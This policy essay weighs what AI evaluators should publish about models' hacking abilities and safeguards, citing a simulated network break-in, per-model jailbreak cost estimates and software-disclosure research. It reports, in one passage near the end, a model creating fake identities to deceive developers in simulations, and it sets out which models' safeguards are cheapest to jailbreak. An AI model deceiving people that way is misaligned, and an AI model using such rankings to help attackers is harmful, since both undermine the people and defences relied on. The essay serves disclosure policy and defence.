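Criminals, foreign governments and competing developers could read a public table of test results as easily as customers could. The danger is capability leakage, in which published results spread dangerous know-how or reveal which model is useful for harm. Its severity depends on what the authority reveals. Fear of misuse seems to be one reason the United States moved its hacking tests into a classified process.

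| What a publication reveals | What an attacker gains | What defenders and buyers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | Little, beyond a reason to try | A lot: time to prepare |
| Which model has it | Little if the developer controls access, more if anyone can download the model | Some: which model to restrict, or to use for defence |
| Which model's safeguards are weakest | Some, until the developer repairs them | A lot: buyers can avoid the model, and its developer has to respond |
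| How the testers or the model did it | A lot | Some: outsiders can check the result, though developers can get the details privately |

### What AISI revealed about its hardest test

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The report revealed that the capability exists and which models have it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the medians for a successful attempt as $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

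AISI also published the conditions that make the result less alarming. It had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also let the models start roughly where an attacker already inside the network would, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Disclosing the mistake gave attackers little help, since it was in AISI's own simulation, and readers need to know about it to judge the result.

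The report has no figures for the models with their safeguards on, so an attacker can't learn from it how hard it is to get the public version to do the same. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it has not yet run the test on another company's models.

AISI's announcement describes in general terms how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. A step-by-step account would be riskier, because the simulated company runs real commercial software and a new technique might also work against a real company. Irregular faced the same problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real products. It published the score (86 of 226 challenges solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol) but left out the technical details of the flaws the model had discovered, because some might still be present in systems people use.

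Even a general description may become risky as models get better at working out the missing details. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information about them.

The Zero Energy report told attackers little new about which model to seek out. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for hacking, the highest in its framework. A model can earn that rating, for example, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at its launch, two weeks before AISI published. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers the version with fewer cyber refusals only to approved security users, so a criminal can't simply pay $168 to break into a company.

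The report was more useful to defenders. On the same day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a call to action, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

Defenders can also use the report, together with AISI's earlier work, to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. If leading downloadable models still trail closed ones at hacking by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra sometime between January and April 2027. AISI warned that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in skill, so it could take longer. But a company that needs months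 to rebuild its network has to start before it knows when such a model will be available.

### What attackers use now

Attackers already seem to be using AI without an official ranking to guide them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The agency attributed this largely to the wide availability of hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers"; the resellers sell unauthorised access to AI models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

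Price and availability therefore seem to matter more to ordinary criminals than which model scores highest on a hacking test. This is only indirect evidence about publication, because AISI had been publishing hacking results by name since the spring and some attackers may have read them. If those results had set off a rush to exploit newly discovered flaws, the rush should have begun to show by autumn. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

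### Pointing misusers to the weakest model

A ranking of models' safeguards is more directly useful to a criminal than a score for hacking ability, because it shows which model to try first. The usual reply is that attackers can find this out for themselves. FAR.AI estimates that finding a jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and over $14,000 for each of two other models. These estimates give an idea of how much money a ranking would save attackers.

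Each dollar spent on Grok has about a 1 in 58 chance of finding a jailbreak, and each dollar spent on Gemini about a 1 in 278 chance. The other two models add almost nothing. An attacker who knew none of this and divided his money equally among the four would have a chance per dollar of about

(1/58 + 1/278) ÷ 4 ≈ 1/190

Without a ranking, an attacker would spend about $190 on average before something worked. A ranking would save him about $130, which is unlikely to determine whether a serious attacker goes ahead.

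Trying different models can also get an attacker caught, though. OpenAI makes its model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and has extended its monitoring of those users. An attacker who starts with a well-protected model may attract attention before he reaches a weak one. A ranking could help him avoid the companies most likely to notice him, which is a better reason to delay publishing a safeguard ranking than the money it would save him.

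Developers publish similar figures themselves when the comparison suits them. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released only in July. Anyone could see from this that Sol had failed to refuse about two in five of those requests. After publishing that, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that an official tester's score for one of its models was too dangerous to release.

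### The precedent of software flaws

A developer named in a ranking also has a stronger reason to fix its model. The best evidence for this effect comes from ordinary software, where researchers have argued for decades about when to reveal a flaw.

Many security researchers now follow "coordinated disclosure". A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the software's maker, sometimes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The maker gets a deadline, typically 45 days from CERT or 90 days from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The researcher usually publishes the flaw once the maker has released a patch or the deadline has passed.

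In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to study how software makers respond when flaws are disclosed. They estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a maker had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, disclosure would raise it to almost 2.5%, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to a little over 40. Makers also responded faster to more severe flaws. The difference disclosure made is large, but some of it may have other causes because the disclosed flaws were not chosen at random.

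Publication can help attackers even after a flaw has been fixed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked when a software maker patched a previously secret flaw. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users are slow to install it.

The developer of a closed AI model doesn't have that problem, because it can change the model or its filters for every user at once. Publishing after a repair should therefore be safer for such a model than for ordinary software.

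The repair may be less reliable, because a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave close variants working. OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, which shows whether old weaknesses have returned but not whether new variants work.

### Models that nobody can repair

Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed makes no sense for a downloadable model. Its developer can improve the next version, but people keep the copies they already have. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the safeguards on these models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Attackers therefore learn little new from a poor safeguard score. The score is still useful to a company that runs such a model for its customers, because the company can add its own filters.

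Capability scores are the more sensitive results for downloadable models, because an attacker can use almost everything such a model can do. Yet governments have published hacking scores for Chinese downloadable models more freely than most other results, which would be odd if they were trying to keep useful information from attackers.

Publishing those hacking scores was probably still right. Anyone can download the models and test them, and companies can strengthen their networks once they know what attacks to expect. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because people can't protect themselves from a new disease as easily as companies can update software. An authority that found a downloadable model unusually useful for making such weapons could warn that one exists without naming it. It could also privately ask the sites hosting the model to remove it, though copies already made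 would remain.

Developers may be able to prevent part of this problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found that this worked for downloadable protein models, but that the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

### Weaknesses that take years to repair

Flaws in cryptography are harder to fix than flaws in software, which its maker can patch in weeks, but easier to fix than flaws in a downloaded model, which nobody can recall. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two advances made with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could explain both without endangering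 anyone's data.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is replacing its older public-key encryption and considering many new schemes. If a weakness is found in one of these now, its designers can easily change or drop the scheme before banks and governments depend on it.

Anthropic was more guarded by the end of the year. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found cryptographic weaknesses and told the US government about them. They said they considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

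The statement still revealed that the weaknesses exist. In cryptography, that could help a well-equipped attacker a good deal, because it shows that a search with a strong enough model can succeed. A 90-day deadline wouldn't work well for a flaw in a widely used cipher, because thousands of organisations might need years to replace the cipher. The details would have to stay secret for most of that time, though other researchers will probably find the same weakness at some point.

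### Scores as advertising

Competing developers can't do much damage with a published score, but they might start competing for a higher one. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra included a 100% score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, alongside results in mathematics and computer use. A company that advertises an unofficial hacking score would presumably advertise a government one too.

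A warning about a model can also advertise it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says both companies are trying to convince investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models aren't too risky. OpenAI had just said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. An investor could take that as a sign of danger or as proof that OpenAI had built something extraordinary.

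News coverage encourages the competition between developers. The Decoder's headline about AISI's spring tests was that GPT-5.5 "matches" Claude Mythos. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test models from other labs, so journalists may soon report which company's model broke in next and how cheaply.

It is much less clear that official scores change what developers build. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work, rather than something developers train for. Customers want models that program well, so developers would probably build models that are better at hacking even if no government published a score. Nobody appears to have measured whether an official hacking score has led a developer to train for a higher one.

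A high score can also lead a developer to restrict its model. OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, which presumably cost it some sales. An authority could strengthen this effect by reporting hacking skill as a hazard. It might announce that a model had crossed a danger threshold and report the state of the model's safeguards, instead of ranking models by hacking skill.

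Without a ranking, network defenders would find it harder to choose a model, but how much they would lose is uncertain. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### What to release, and when

A regulator can safely announce immediately that models have acquired a dangerous skill, provided that it leaves out the method and that someone can use the warning to prepare. Once models are on sale, it can also name them when it publishes hacking test results, along with the test conditions and margin of error. It can publish safeguard test results for downloadable models immediately, because waiting won't get the safeguards fixed.

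Regulators can also publish most behaviour results. The AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra had created fake identities to deceive software developers. Customers need to know about this behaviour, and criminals could think of the tactic without reading the report.

A regulator should wait to publish safeguard results that name a closed model until the developer has repaired the weakness or a fixed deadline has passed. Arora's evidence suggests that the prospect of publication would speed up the repair. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator could publish a broad grade and still withhold the jailbreak. It can publish technical details of software flaws once the software's makers have released patches and users have had time to install them.

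An authority should not publish jailbreaks that still work, instructions for making weapons, or the name of a downloadable model that is unusually useful for making biological weapons. It should keep details of a weakness in a widely used cipher secret until most organisations have replaced the cipher, unless someone else publishes the details first.
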